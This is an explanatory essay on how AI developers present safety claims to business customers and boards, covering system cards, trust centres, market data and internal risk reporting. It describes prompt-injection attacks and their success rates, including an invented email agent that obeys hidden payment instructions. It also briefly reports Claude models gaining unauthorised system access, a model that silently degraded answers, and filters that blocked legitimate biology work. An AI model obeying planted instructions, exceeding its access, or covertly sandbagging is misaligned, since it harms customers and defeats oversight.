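# How organisations communicate AI safety practices to business audiences

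## What do companies tell business customers about AI safety, and where do they say it?

Businesses buy artificial intelligence (AI) as a chatbot for their staff, a feature inside software they already use, or direct access to a model that their own programmers can build on. Some sellers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Others, such as Salesforce, sell business software with AI built into it. All of them make safety claims, which are statements that a company's AI system, or its way of building it, limits some kind of harm.

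Few readers of such claims could rerun the tests behind them, so they have to rely on the kind of document, who wrote it, and whether it comes with any assurance. Assurance here means evidence about the system or the company from an outside party, such as an audit or independent test.

### The meanings of "safety"

A privacy officer who asks whether a chatbot is safe usually wants to know whether the seller will keep, read or train on what employees type into it. Security concerns attackers, who might steal a password or hide instructions in an email so that an AI system reading it follows them (prompt injection). Reliability concerns failures that happen without an attacker, especially hallucinations, in which the system states something false or cites a source that does not support its claim. Sellers also use "safety" to mean avoiding bias, where a system treats some groups or opinions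 worse than others, and avoiding harmful content, such as encouragement of self-harm.

AI safety has gained two more meanings as the technology has developed. The first concerns AI agents, which are systems that act for the user by running code, sending messages or operating a computer. A business wants to be sure that its agents do only what it asked. The second concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that a model causes disaster by acting in ways its developer did not intend or helps someone do serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon. Frontier developers address catastrophic risk in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

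A data leak hurts the customer, while a biological weapon would hurt the customer no more than anyone else. Because "safety" can refer to preventing either harm, a seller can improve safety in one sense while the customer loses some of it in the other, and readers can't tell from the word alone which sense is meant.

*Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable generally available model for technical work, uses "safety" in several senses. Under "Safeguards", Anthropic describes barriers against misuse, since someone could use the model for large cyberattacks or to develop dangerous bioweapons. When a filter flags a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead. A drug company might consider this a defect, and Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to life scientists whose work it has verified. A few lines below, the company writes that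 it tests its models against its standards for "safety, security, and reliability", and it refers the reader to another document for the results. Under "Data retention", Anthropic states that Fable models require the storage of data for 30 days "for safety monitoring by default", which a customer's privacy officer would consider a risk.

Under zero data retention, a developer does not keep prompts or answers after processing a request. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a September 2026 announcement, Anthropic argued that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, so a developer that checks each exchange and then immediately deletes it will miss the misuse. Anthropic therefore required data to be kept for 30 days, but many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found models with that condition difficult to use. In response, Anthropic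 changed the design so that customers could hold the stored data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated monitoring looks for patterns and sends warnings to the customer's staff.

OpenAI had already previewed a rival solution in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on August 19. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies and reported that OpenAI was testing a system with early customers that would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Anthropic's new arrangement was due to reach customers in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, according to its support site, Anthropic lets eligible organisations use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, which puts their privacy ahead of the monitoring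 it had described as necessary.

### Who reads the claims

Procurement and security staff decide whether a supplier may handle the company's data, and on what terms. Their questions are narrow. One participant in Anthropic's redesign, speaking for a membership body, said a systemically important bank had to settle who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a human may look. If a new supplier stores data, the business may also have to notify all its customers and amend their contracts.

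Executives at the customer use safety information to decide whether to use AI in a given part of the business and how much risk to accept there. One professional firm told Anthropic that the new safeguards allowed it to use AI for regulated and sensitive work that had been off limits.

A seller's executives and directors have to decide whether to release a product, hold it back or change it. On its Transparency Hub, a public set of pages on its models and policies, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports that set out the dangers of its systems and its decisions on whether to keep developing and deploying them. The company publishes a report every three to six months and shares it with its board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors. At Microsoft, senior leaders hold quarterly oversight meetings with a Responsible AI Council, which the company's president, Brad Smith,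 co-leads.

Investors want to know whether AI could materially raise or lower a company's value, but they have the least information. Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations, examined the AI disclosures of 50 of the world's largest companies in 2025. In *Enterprise AI*, it reports significant gaps in the quality and consistency of these disclosures. Most of those companies presumably use AI more than they sell it, so the finding applies to corporate reporting in general and only partly to AI developers' claims.

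### The documents, in the order a buyer meets them

The sales page usually comes first. The seller writes this public page and needs no outside approval to publish it. Anthropic's page for Fable 5.2 has a long table comparing the model's scores with those of its own earlier models and models from OpenAI and Google. Every row measures capabilities, from coding to robotics. The page gives safety results one sentence and refers readers elsewhere for more.

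A buyer who is still interested goes to the trust centre, a company web page that gathers security, privacy and AI governance documents for customers. Anthropic lists several credentials for its commercial products, including the information security standard ISO 27001 and SOC 2 reports, and invites customers to request copies through its trust portal. The likely readers are security and compliance staff. Outsiders have checked only some of what they find there. The research firm Forrester notes in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that Anthropic also posted its own white paper on data retention, which includes the cases in which it keeps data for longer than 30 days. The white paper is useful, but it is the seller's account of itself, so customers have to check who wrote each document.

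Next, the customer's security team sends questions, or looks up answers that the supplier has already given. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released the current version of a standard form, the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026). Its questions follow the Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix*, a spreadsheet of 243 control objectives in 18 areas of security. Suppliers can post their answers in a public registry. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains that answers at the first level are self-assessments. The Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* also offers an automated check that scores a submission and adds a badge to the listing. The software can presumably catch missing or evasive answers, but someone has to inspect the supplier's practices to confirm that they match what it wrote.

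A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a model to report the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, is a typical recent example. System cards mainly suit researchers and technically trained buyers. For other readers, Anthropic publishes plain-language summaries with many figures in its Transparency Hub. These summaries do not always cover the same topics. Anthropic (2026) summarised political even-handedness and honesty for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 5.5, but elections and the safety of agents for the smaller Haiku 5.5. A business choosing between the two would need the full cards for much of the comparison.

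The card includes some unflattering information. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly more wrong answers to factual questions than its predecessor, though also more right ones, and that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low". Such admissions are some evidence that the card is more than advertising. Anthropic writes the card itself, but it names the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and the evaluation group METR among the organisations that have tested its models.

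The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, publishes companies' replies to an international questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The OECD's name on the questionnaire does not mean that it verified the answers. Anthropic answers several of the questions on testing by referring readers to its own Transparency Hub.

Annual responsible AI reports, which are likely read by customers, regulators and policy staff, describe the company and leave most of the detail on individual models to system cards. In its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), the third in the series, Microsoft says that from July 2025 to June 2026 it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also handled more than 450 cases of what it calls Sensitive Uses, nearly 30% of which were custom systems for customers. These figures show that the programme is large, but a buyer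 cannot learn from them how often a review stopped or changed a product. Microsoft compiled the figures itself and names no auditor for them in the report's opening chapters.

Google published its equivalent in February. The announcement, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026), is by the people who run trust and safety at Google and responsibility at its AI laboratory, DeepMind. They write that responsibility "is not only about stopping bad outputs" but also about broad access to AI, and their examples include flood forecasts for 700 million people. Broad access may well be good, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to know how often the product fails.

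Certificates are the only documents here that an outsider issues. When they discuss safety, AI companies most often mention certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. An accredited body examines the company and issues the certificate, which customers' procurement staff keep on file.

The contract comes last and turns some of the earlier promises into obligations. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, customers own their outputs and the company treats their content as confidential. Lawyers write the contract, often starting from the seller's standard terms, and an outsider reads it closely only if a dispute reaches a court or an arbitrator.

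### Outcome claims and technical disclosures

In a summary of its progress on voluntary commitments to the White House, Salesforce reports 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises, which are simulated attacks meant to expose weaknesses. It credits this work with a "35% reduction in toxic, biased, or unsafe outputs" for one of its marketing features. This is an outcome claim, meaning a safety claim about results for the customer, such as fewer errors or no data leaks. Executives can understand the figure immediately, but the summary, which links to a longer white paper, gives neither the starting rate nor the test. A 35% reduction could mean a fall from 20 bad outputs to 13 in every hundred, or in every hundred thousand.

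A technical disclosure is a published account of how a system was tested, under what conditions and with what results. One example is Anthropic's account of prompt injection against Haiku 5.5. On a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 7.1%, compared with 83.2% for the older Haiku 4.5. Anthropic adds that the model was tested without the extra protections in its products. Attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time in coding, 4.0% when the model used software tools, and 24.4% when it operated a computer through the screen. A business that wants an agent to write code therefore faces a very different risk from one that wants an agent to click through its accounting system, and the overall figure doesn't show this difference.

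An outcome claim addresses the buyer's question but omits the conditions the buyer would need to judge whether the answer applies to them. A technical disclosure includes those conditions but leaves the buyer to work out the answer. More detail doesn't solve this problem by itself, because no developer has run its published tests on the customer's own files, staff and attackers. A more precise description of a test also makes it clearer that the customer's circumstances are different.

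Sellers simplify, and some simplification is honest and necessary. One legal limit is substantiation, which requires a company to have evidence for a factual claim before advertising it. Critics use "AI washing" to mean exaggerating what a product's AI does or falsely claiming that the product uses AI, and "safetywashing" to mean making a product or company look safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is.

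### Who answers for harm

A buyer who has read AI companies' safety documents may still not know who is to blame when something goes wrong. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, examines how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. The researchers searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept the top 25 results per company after removing duplicates and irrelevant pages. The resulting 75 documents, all collected by July 2025, comprised 38 updates, 28 opinion or perspective pieces and nine help or research pages. The researchers used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of what a text takes for granted, whom it puts in charge and what it omits. Two of them developed the coding scheme on samples, and one coded the whole set.

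De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely. The companies described their own duties to test models and build in safeguards, but they also assigned duties to users, through usage policies and warnings against trusting the system too much, and to governments and civil society. The researchers use "accountability" to mean the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened, and they found that the companies defined it only vaguely. Google, for example, advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI. The companies also presented safety as a process that never ends, because nobody can foresee every use of a model. That is probably true, but the researchers point out that it also leaves room for failure.

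This finding may not fully apply to business customers. The study covers three companies, another reader might code the same passages differently, and the researchers say their readings do not generalise. More importantly, they left Microsoft out because most of its documents addressed other businesses, and they excluded marketing material. They also did not include contracts, where a business customer would expect to find out who pays. The finding is therefore about public statements, and a company with vague blog posts could still have exact contract terms.

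The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, treats it as an open question whether the companies that develop AI systems or those that buy them should be held accountable. Anthropic's new arrangement for stored data raises the same question on a smaller scale. Regulated customers asked for their own staff, rather than Anthropic's, to review any warnings of misuse, and Anthropic agreed. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say who would be accountable if a bank's reviewer dismissed a warning that turned out to be a real attack.

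## Does a reputation for safety win business customers?

Anthropic presents itself as the frontier developer most committed to safety. By late 2025, by several estimates, businesses were spending more on its models than on any other developer's. Its reputation for safety may help explain those sales, but its Claude models were also unusually good at writing software at the time, and many customers bought them for that.

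### How Anthropic connects safety with sales

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, founded the company with six other former OpenAI employees, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, a Fortune cover story, Kahn (2025) describes how the company then found what Amodei calls "synergies" between its safety research and products that businesses want.

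Some of that research concerns alignment, which means getting models to follow human intentions and instructions, and some concerns interpretability, which means working out why a model gives a particular output. Businesses face the same problems when their chatbots ignore instructions or give answers nobody can explain. Anthropic also tries to stop users from persuading its models to ignore their limits, which protects customers whose chatbots might otherwise reveal company secrets or produce hate speech.

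Kate Jensen, who led Anthropic's sales before taking over its business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, which she judges by asking, "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" Reliability in this sense only partly overlaps with safety. A model that carried out every instruction, including one to help build a weapon, would pass Jensen's test but fail Anthropic's safety standards. A safeguard working as designed can also make a model fail her test, for example by causing it to refuse a biologist's legitimate question.

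Amodei also argues that companies that sell to consumers tend to end up selling advertising, which gives them an incentive to make their products addictive, while a company that sells to businesses can earn its money from useful work. This may explain why people worried about safety would choose to sell to businesses, but it doesn't show that businesses choose them because of safety.

The best evidence that a reputation for safety wins some business customers comes from Salesforce. Nick Johnston, who leads its strategic technology partnerships, told Kahn that Salesforce's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards a closer relationship with Anthropic because they felt that Claude was more secure than its competitors. Kahn adds that public safety benchmarks from independent organisations support this view, but does not name them. Johnston's account is second-hand and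 comes from a business partner, but it describes requests from customers, especially in heavily regulated industries, where one would expect such demand.

### How large the lead is

The most often quoted market figures come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Between June 30 and July 10, 2025, the firm surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies with at least 5,000 employees or start-ups that had raised at least $5 million (Menlo Ventures, 2025). It asked what share of their AI workloads ran on each model and weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications. Anthropic came first with 32%, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

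OpenAI disputes these numbers. *How Anthropic's safety first approach won over big business* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI objected to the small sample and to Menlo's stake in Anthropic, and said that it had 1 million paying business customers to Anthropic's 330,000. The objections are reasonable, but evidence from other sources also puts Anthropic ahead. Figures that the two companies gave investors in the summer of 2025 show Anthropic earning slightly more from programmers' direct access to their models, at $3.1 billion against $2.9 billion. HSBC also estimated that Anthropic led on spending. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) made the same estimate from a larger Menlo survey of about 500 American decision-makers and published financial results.

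Ramp, which provides corporate cards and finance software, instead measures the share of American businesses on its platform that pay each AI company. VentureBeat (2026) puts the sample at more than 50,000 businesses. Ramp's customers may well be younger and more technical than the average firm, but the data are payment records, so they don't depend on what a manager remembers or wants to say. The January figures come from Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, the April figures from *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, and the latest from *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*.

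| Source | Period | Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Use of models in live products | 32% | 25% | 20% |
| HSBC, cited by Kahn | November 2025 | Total spending on AI | 40% | 29% | 22% |
| Tully and colleagues | 2025 | Spending on language models | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Ramp | January 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% |
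| Ramp | April 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | 34.4% | 32.3% | – |
| Ramp | Later in 2026 | Businesses that pay the company | 42.4% | 39.5% | – |

In January 2026, far more businesses were paying OpenAI than Anthropic, although the estimates for 2025 put Anthropic ahead in customer spending. Both can be true if Anthropic had fewer customers but each used its models heavily. Programmers use AI heavily because a coding agent can run for hours.

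Winning a customer also means less in AI than in most software markets. Among businesses that pay Anthropic or OpenAI, 52% pay both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). A business that gives its programmers Claude and everyone else ChatGPT counts as a customer of both.

### Coding as the rival explanation

Kahn credits safety with part of Anthropic's success but gives performance the larger role, and most of the customers in the cover story talk about performance. The design software company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns typed instructions into working apps because Claude wrote better code, and kept OpenAI's and Google's models for other features. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. The drug company Novo Nordisk compared many models before building a system around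 Claude that cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to about 10 to 15 minutes. Distribution also helped, because Amazon, which has committed $8 billion to Anthropic, offers Claude through the world's largest cloud service, where many businesses already keep their data.

In its mid-2025 survey, Menlo explains Anthropic's rise without mentioning safety, although Menlo would gain from a flattering account of the company. It credits coding, a training method that works well for tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic's early work on agents. By the end of the year, Tully and colleagues put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54%, compared with 21% for OpenAI.

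Anthropic has 54% of coding but 40% of all spending on language models, so its share of everything else must be below 40%. OpenAI has 21% of coding and 27% overall, so its share of everything else must be above 27%. If Menlo measured both on the same basis, and if coding makes up more than about two-fifths of the spending, OpenAI leads in all other work combined. A general reputation for safety should help Anthropic sell models for work on contracts and customer service at least as much as for coding, so a lead confined to coding would be evidence against safety as the explanation.

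Better evidence would come from a period when rivals had caught up on coding. If customers chose Anthropic for performance, it should then have lost ground, especially since it charged more. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, thinks early 2026 was roughly such a period. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian judges OpenAI's coding product, Codex, to be roughly comparable with Anthropic's Claude Code, arguably better on some benchmarks, and cheaper. Yet among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic was winning about 70% of its contests with OpenAI, even though a shortage of computing power forced it to limit customers' usage.

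Something besides benchmark scores and price was therefore attracting buyers. Kharazian guesses that Claude had become fashionable, helped by a backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had raised concerns with the department about autonomous weapons and surveillance, so the backlash may have improved Anthropic's reputation for restraint. That is close to a reputation for safety, but it differs from a bank's belief that Claude will not leak its files. The dispute can also explain only part of Anthropic's gains, which were already rapid in January, before it began. Benchmarks may also miss qualities that programmers notice in daily use.

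Market share by industry would help to separate the causes. If reputation matters, Anthropic should do best in finance and health care, even for work that involves no code. A choice experiment would be more direct. Researchers would show corporate buyers pairs of imaginary suppliers whose price, coding score, error rate and data terms varied at random, and ask which they would pick. They could then estimate how much more buyers would pay for stronger data protection when performance was equal. By putting Anthropic's name on some of the suppliers, they could also estimate what its reputation is worth apart from the product. The choices would be hypothetical, but buyers would have to give something up to get more safety, which ordinary surveys rarely ask them to do.

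### What buyers say they want

In its 2024 survey, Menlo asked organisations why they had moved to a new language model. They cited security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%), according to a passage from Menlo that the programmer and blogger Willison (2024) quotes.

Safety comes first, but this result is weaker than it looks. Only five points separate the top answer from the bottom one, so sampling error alone could reorder them. Menlo also combined security and safety into one answer, so a manager worried about stolen passwords would have given the same answer as one worried about harmful outputs. It listed performance and capabilities separately, though they are hard to tell apart. In the same passage, Menlo writes that some enterprises left OpenAI's GPT-4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the newer model became "state-of-the-art", which refers to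 performance.

By mid-2025 Menlo was reporting that performance drives buyers' decisions. It also found that switching suppliers was rare. Of the builders it asked, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same company in the previous year, 23% had not changed models, and 11% had moved to another supplier.

The two surveys are compatible if buyers treat safety mainly as an entry requirement. A hospital might rule out every supplier that can't meet its privacy rules and then choose the best model among those left. It could then truthfully give either "security" or "performance" as its reason. On this reading, a seller loses a lot by falling below the requirement but gains rather little by going far above it. A seller's own safety measures can also take it below the requirement, as happened with Anthropic's customers in 2026.

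### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with much stricter safeguards than its earlier models, including filters that pass flagged questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter.

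According to Forrester's June note to buyers, Anthropic said at launch that the weaker model took over in under 5% of sessions. This average doesn't show how unevenly the filters affected customers. A law firm might hardly have noticed them, while a drug company would have run into them constantly.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to AI models, as saying that some of his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business presumably gains when customers use several models, but Axios also describes the interventions as a major criticism among developers. Anthropic's support site states that the company charges customers for some requests that its filters block before the model has answered, including those on biology. The charges are meant to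 disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards.

One safeguard caused more anger than the rest because users could not see it. When Fable 5 detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the systems that train large models, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page system card. Fortune (2026) reported that the backlash began within hours of the release. Willison (2026), citing Wired, reported that Anthropic apologised on June 11, said "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. The episode contradicted Jensen's sales argument, since a customer who receives a secretly weakened answer can't know whether the model did what they asked.

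CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the 30-day storage rule had kept banks, health providers and law firms from adopting the models, because storing the data would have broken their privacy obligations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out protections that many buyers would find reassuring, but they did not solve this problem. By default, no employee can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can look when an automated system flags possible harm, and a log that they cannot alter records each access.

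Anthropic gave way on most of these points within three months. In August it cut biology interventions by about 85%. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company also worked with more than 100 customers on the arrangement that lets businesses hold the stored data themselves, which entered public beta in late November. When Fable 5.1 came out, Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* called zero retention and price the big win for customers, ahead of the model's advances in coding.

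These changes did not necessarily make the models more dangerous. Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology filter with advice from experts, and says the new version still generally catches harmful requests. The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which have both good and bad uses, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional drug development. But Anthropic's announcement gives a figure only for the interventions it removed. Customers could see that the filter intervened less often, but they had no way to check how many dangerous requests got through.

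Anthropic and OpenAI both faced commercial pressure over their safeguards but responded differently. In the week that Anthropic relaxed its filters, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its upcoming Astra model might slow or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* points out that both companies were preparing to go public and had to reassure governments and investors at the same time.

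The complaints suggest that businesses are more willing to pay for safety measures that also protect them. They objected to measures that protected the world but disadvantaged them, and helped design measures that protected them too. Anthropic monitors for stolen employee credentials as well as attempts to build weapons, and large banks accepted this monitoring once they could hold the data. "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection," said Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

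### Whether to advertise safety at all

Airlines decided long ago that advertising safety does more harm than good. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026), an August article in Fortune, argues that Anthropic should learn from them. Gioino draws on the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines were following unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, because any of these might make a reader think of a crash. The objection is that a company that keeps promising safety reminds people of the danger, and that claiming to be the safe one implies the rest of the industry is not.

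Gioino's main example of an airline that broke the rule is Pan Am, which advertised its security in the 1980s, during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. The campaign looked terrible afterwards because the bombing had contradicted it, whether or not mentioning security had made passengers nervous, so the example supports a somewhat different lesson. Anthropic runs the same risk. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and such news probably does more damage to a company known for safety than to one that never raised the subject.

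Gioino also cites polls that show how little Americans trust AI. In one, by Quinnipiac, more than three-quarters said they trusted it only rarely or sometimes. But the polls are about AI in general, and people could distrust it for many reasons besides Amodei's warnings.

Amodei had answered a similar charge ten days earlier, from critics who blamed him for turning the public against AI. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and says people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry of looking for new ways to cheat them. He doubts that a cheerful marketing campaign would help, since most people now find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, but he says actually curing it would. He concedes that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world" (also quoted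 in Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash*, 2026). Amodei and Gioino disagree about whether Amodei's warnings do harm, but they agree that advertising will not restore trust.

Neither of them is writing mainly about corporate buyers, and the airline comparison mostly fails for those buyers. Passengers can avoid thinking about crashes because regulators and engineers do it for them. But a bank's security staff have to ask about risk before they can approve a supplier, just as an airline would never buy aircraft without asking about maintenance. If a seller avoids the subject, the bank's staff will assume the worst or buy from someone else. Public unease doesn't seem to have put corporate buyers off, either. Semafor reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, while the backlash was building.

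The comparison holds better for Anthropic's public statements. Directors and employees read the news too, and a warning that AI could help terrorists may make a board nervous about buying it, even though the warning contains nothing about the organisation's own exposure. Anthropic's sales material for large organisations is much narrower. *Claude Enterprise* says to buyers in regulated industries that the product "meets the data retention, access, and audit policies that typically block adoption".

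## How do safety teams present their work to executives and boards?

The executives who approve a company's safety claims rarely run the tests behind them. They rely on summaries from their own staff, much as customers rely on summaries from the seller. The staff usually want something from the executives, such as a bigger budget or a later launch, and this affects the facts they pass on and the reasons they give.

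### From test report to board paper

Companies differ in how they report risk, but a finding often reaches the board in four steps. The testers write a test report. A risk manager enters the main results in a risk register, a running list of possible problems that records how likely and how serious each one is and who is dealing with it. Managers give each entry a summary rating, often a colour. The ratings then go into a board paper, which directors read before a meeting.

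In an invented example, a software company is about to sell an AI agent that reads a customer's email and pays its invoices. The safety team sends the agent 400 emails with hidden instructions to pay a stranger, and the agent obeys 12 of them, or 3%. Fifty of the emails hide the instructions in an attached document, and the agent obeys 10 of those, or 20%, compared with less than 1% of the rest. The team recommends that a person approve every payment to a new account, and notes that nobody has built this approval step yet.

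The risk manager has one line for each risk, and writes that 3% of attacks succeed and that human approval of new payees will control the problem. The risk manager leaves out the figure for attachments, even though invoices usually arrive that way.

Managers then apply the company's standard scale, on which any probability below 5% counts as "unlikely". The company designed the scale for the yearly probability of events such as fires, but the testers' 3% is the chance that a single email works. If each email had a separate 3% chance, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The managers leave out "per email" when they rate the risk, so they label a near-certain event "unlikely". Because the register lists a control, the managers also lower the rating from amber to green.

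The board paper covers the whole launch on one page. It reports that the company has finished security testing and lists 14 known risks, none rated red. The directors don't learn that one green rating depends on an approval step that doesn't exist.

Nobody in this example lies, and everyone has a sensible reason to be brief. But each person works from the previous summary, so nobody after the first step would notice what was missing.

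Companies publish little about how their safety teams report to executives and boards, but interviews with staff suggest that qualifications get lost. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), one interviewee said that colleagues sometimes called a model complete when it needed a disclaimer that the team was still updating and validating it. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, reports that engineers and data scientists often lack training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff, who struggle to give engineers instructions they can carry out. Even frontier developers may describe only vaguely how they report risk to the board. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Nvidia 10% for its system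 of reporting risk to senior management and directors.

A crude risk rating does less damage when it comes before the tests, because people then use it to decide how closely to examine a system, not as a substitute for what they find. The consulting firm Accenture told Fortune in 2024 that it assesses the risk of each client's AI project before work begins, and that a high rating, such as one for a system that helps decide on loans, triggers a series of tests.

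### Recasting safety as a business matter

In late 2019, Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on responsible AI, the usual corporate name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. Eleven did this work voluntarily, on top of their official jobs. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press. Some therefore raised hypothetical questions in meetings, such as "What if ProPublica [an American investigative newsroom] found out about ...?" Others argued that reducing a risk before launch costs far less than repairing the damage afterwards. Staff in product teams often had to describe their work in terms of clicks, new users or the share of customers who leave.

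In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) found similar tactics in 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff. A researcher they call Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams and offered to help them "make a better product", because in Kate's experience everyone could support that. Product managers, who worked to launch dates set by senior leaders, controlled the time and money that staff needed for tests.

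This approach had drawbacks. Translating the work into business terms took time, and some staff told Rakova and colleagues that misleading metrics were a bigger threat than no metrics. Clicks, for example, can't show whether a system treats two groups differently. Volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. A successful intervention may also leave nothing to count, because the scandal or lawsuit it prevented never happens.

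Safety teams that make a financial argument may also be asked for financial proof. James, an intern at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unrestricted than by restricting it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Without it, the company kept pursuing the growth in use that the team was questioning. The burden of proof fell on the people raising the concern, who had to rely on data that the company did not collect well.

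Staff also described more serious personal effects, including stress and fear for their careers, which Ali and colleagues found were worse for people from marginalised backgrounds. One interviewee, Dave, left a company partly because he expected to discover a problem near launch and have to blow the whistle without any protection. These effects probably came more from a lack of authority than from the choice of words, since Dave would have had less need to persuade anyone if he had been able to stop a launch.

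Some employees may not be translating ethical reasons into business ones at all. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, found that most participants reasoned from ethical values surprisingly rarely, and instead considered the law, company policy and ordinary business practice. Rakova's and Ali's interviewees were mainly people who had chosen or accepted responsible AI work, so they would feel the difference between their own reasons and the company's more strongly than a typical product manager.

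Deng and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, find that conditions have improved, as more companies have created dedicated roles and routine procedures for this work since about 2023. But more than 120 of the 161 studies still mention that companies give it lower priority than other AI development. Staff's arguments to leaders include long-term profit, reputation, customer demand and regulation. Two studies found that work on explaining a system's decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. Similarly, Anthropic changed its data rules after customers complained.

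Deng and colleagues also warn that relying too heavily on the profit argument can reduce the work to branding. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only when they suited the business. If profit is the only argument, a company has no reason to fix harm to people who aren't its customers, unless it fears a scandal or the law. Catastrophic misuse is the extreme case, since almost none of the victims would be customers.

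Ali's team contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the study probably misses the most restricted employees. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used interviews, and only two included controlled experiments. These studies show which arguments staff believe in, but not how often the same request would have succeeded without the business case. In a survey reported in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations* (2025), 57% of respondents saw a strong connection between responsible AI and financial performance. Managers who share that view may be easier to persuade, but they could still ask for the kind of proof that James's team couldn't find.

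### The Challenger precedent

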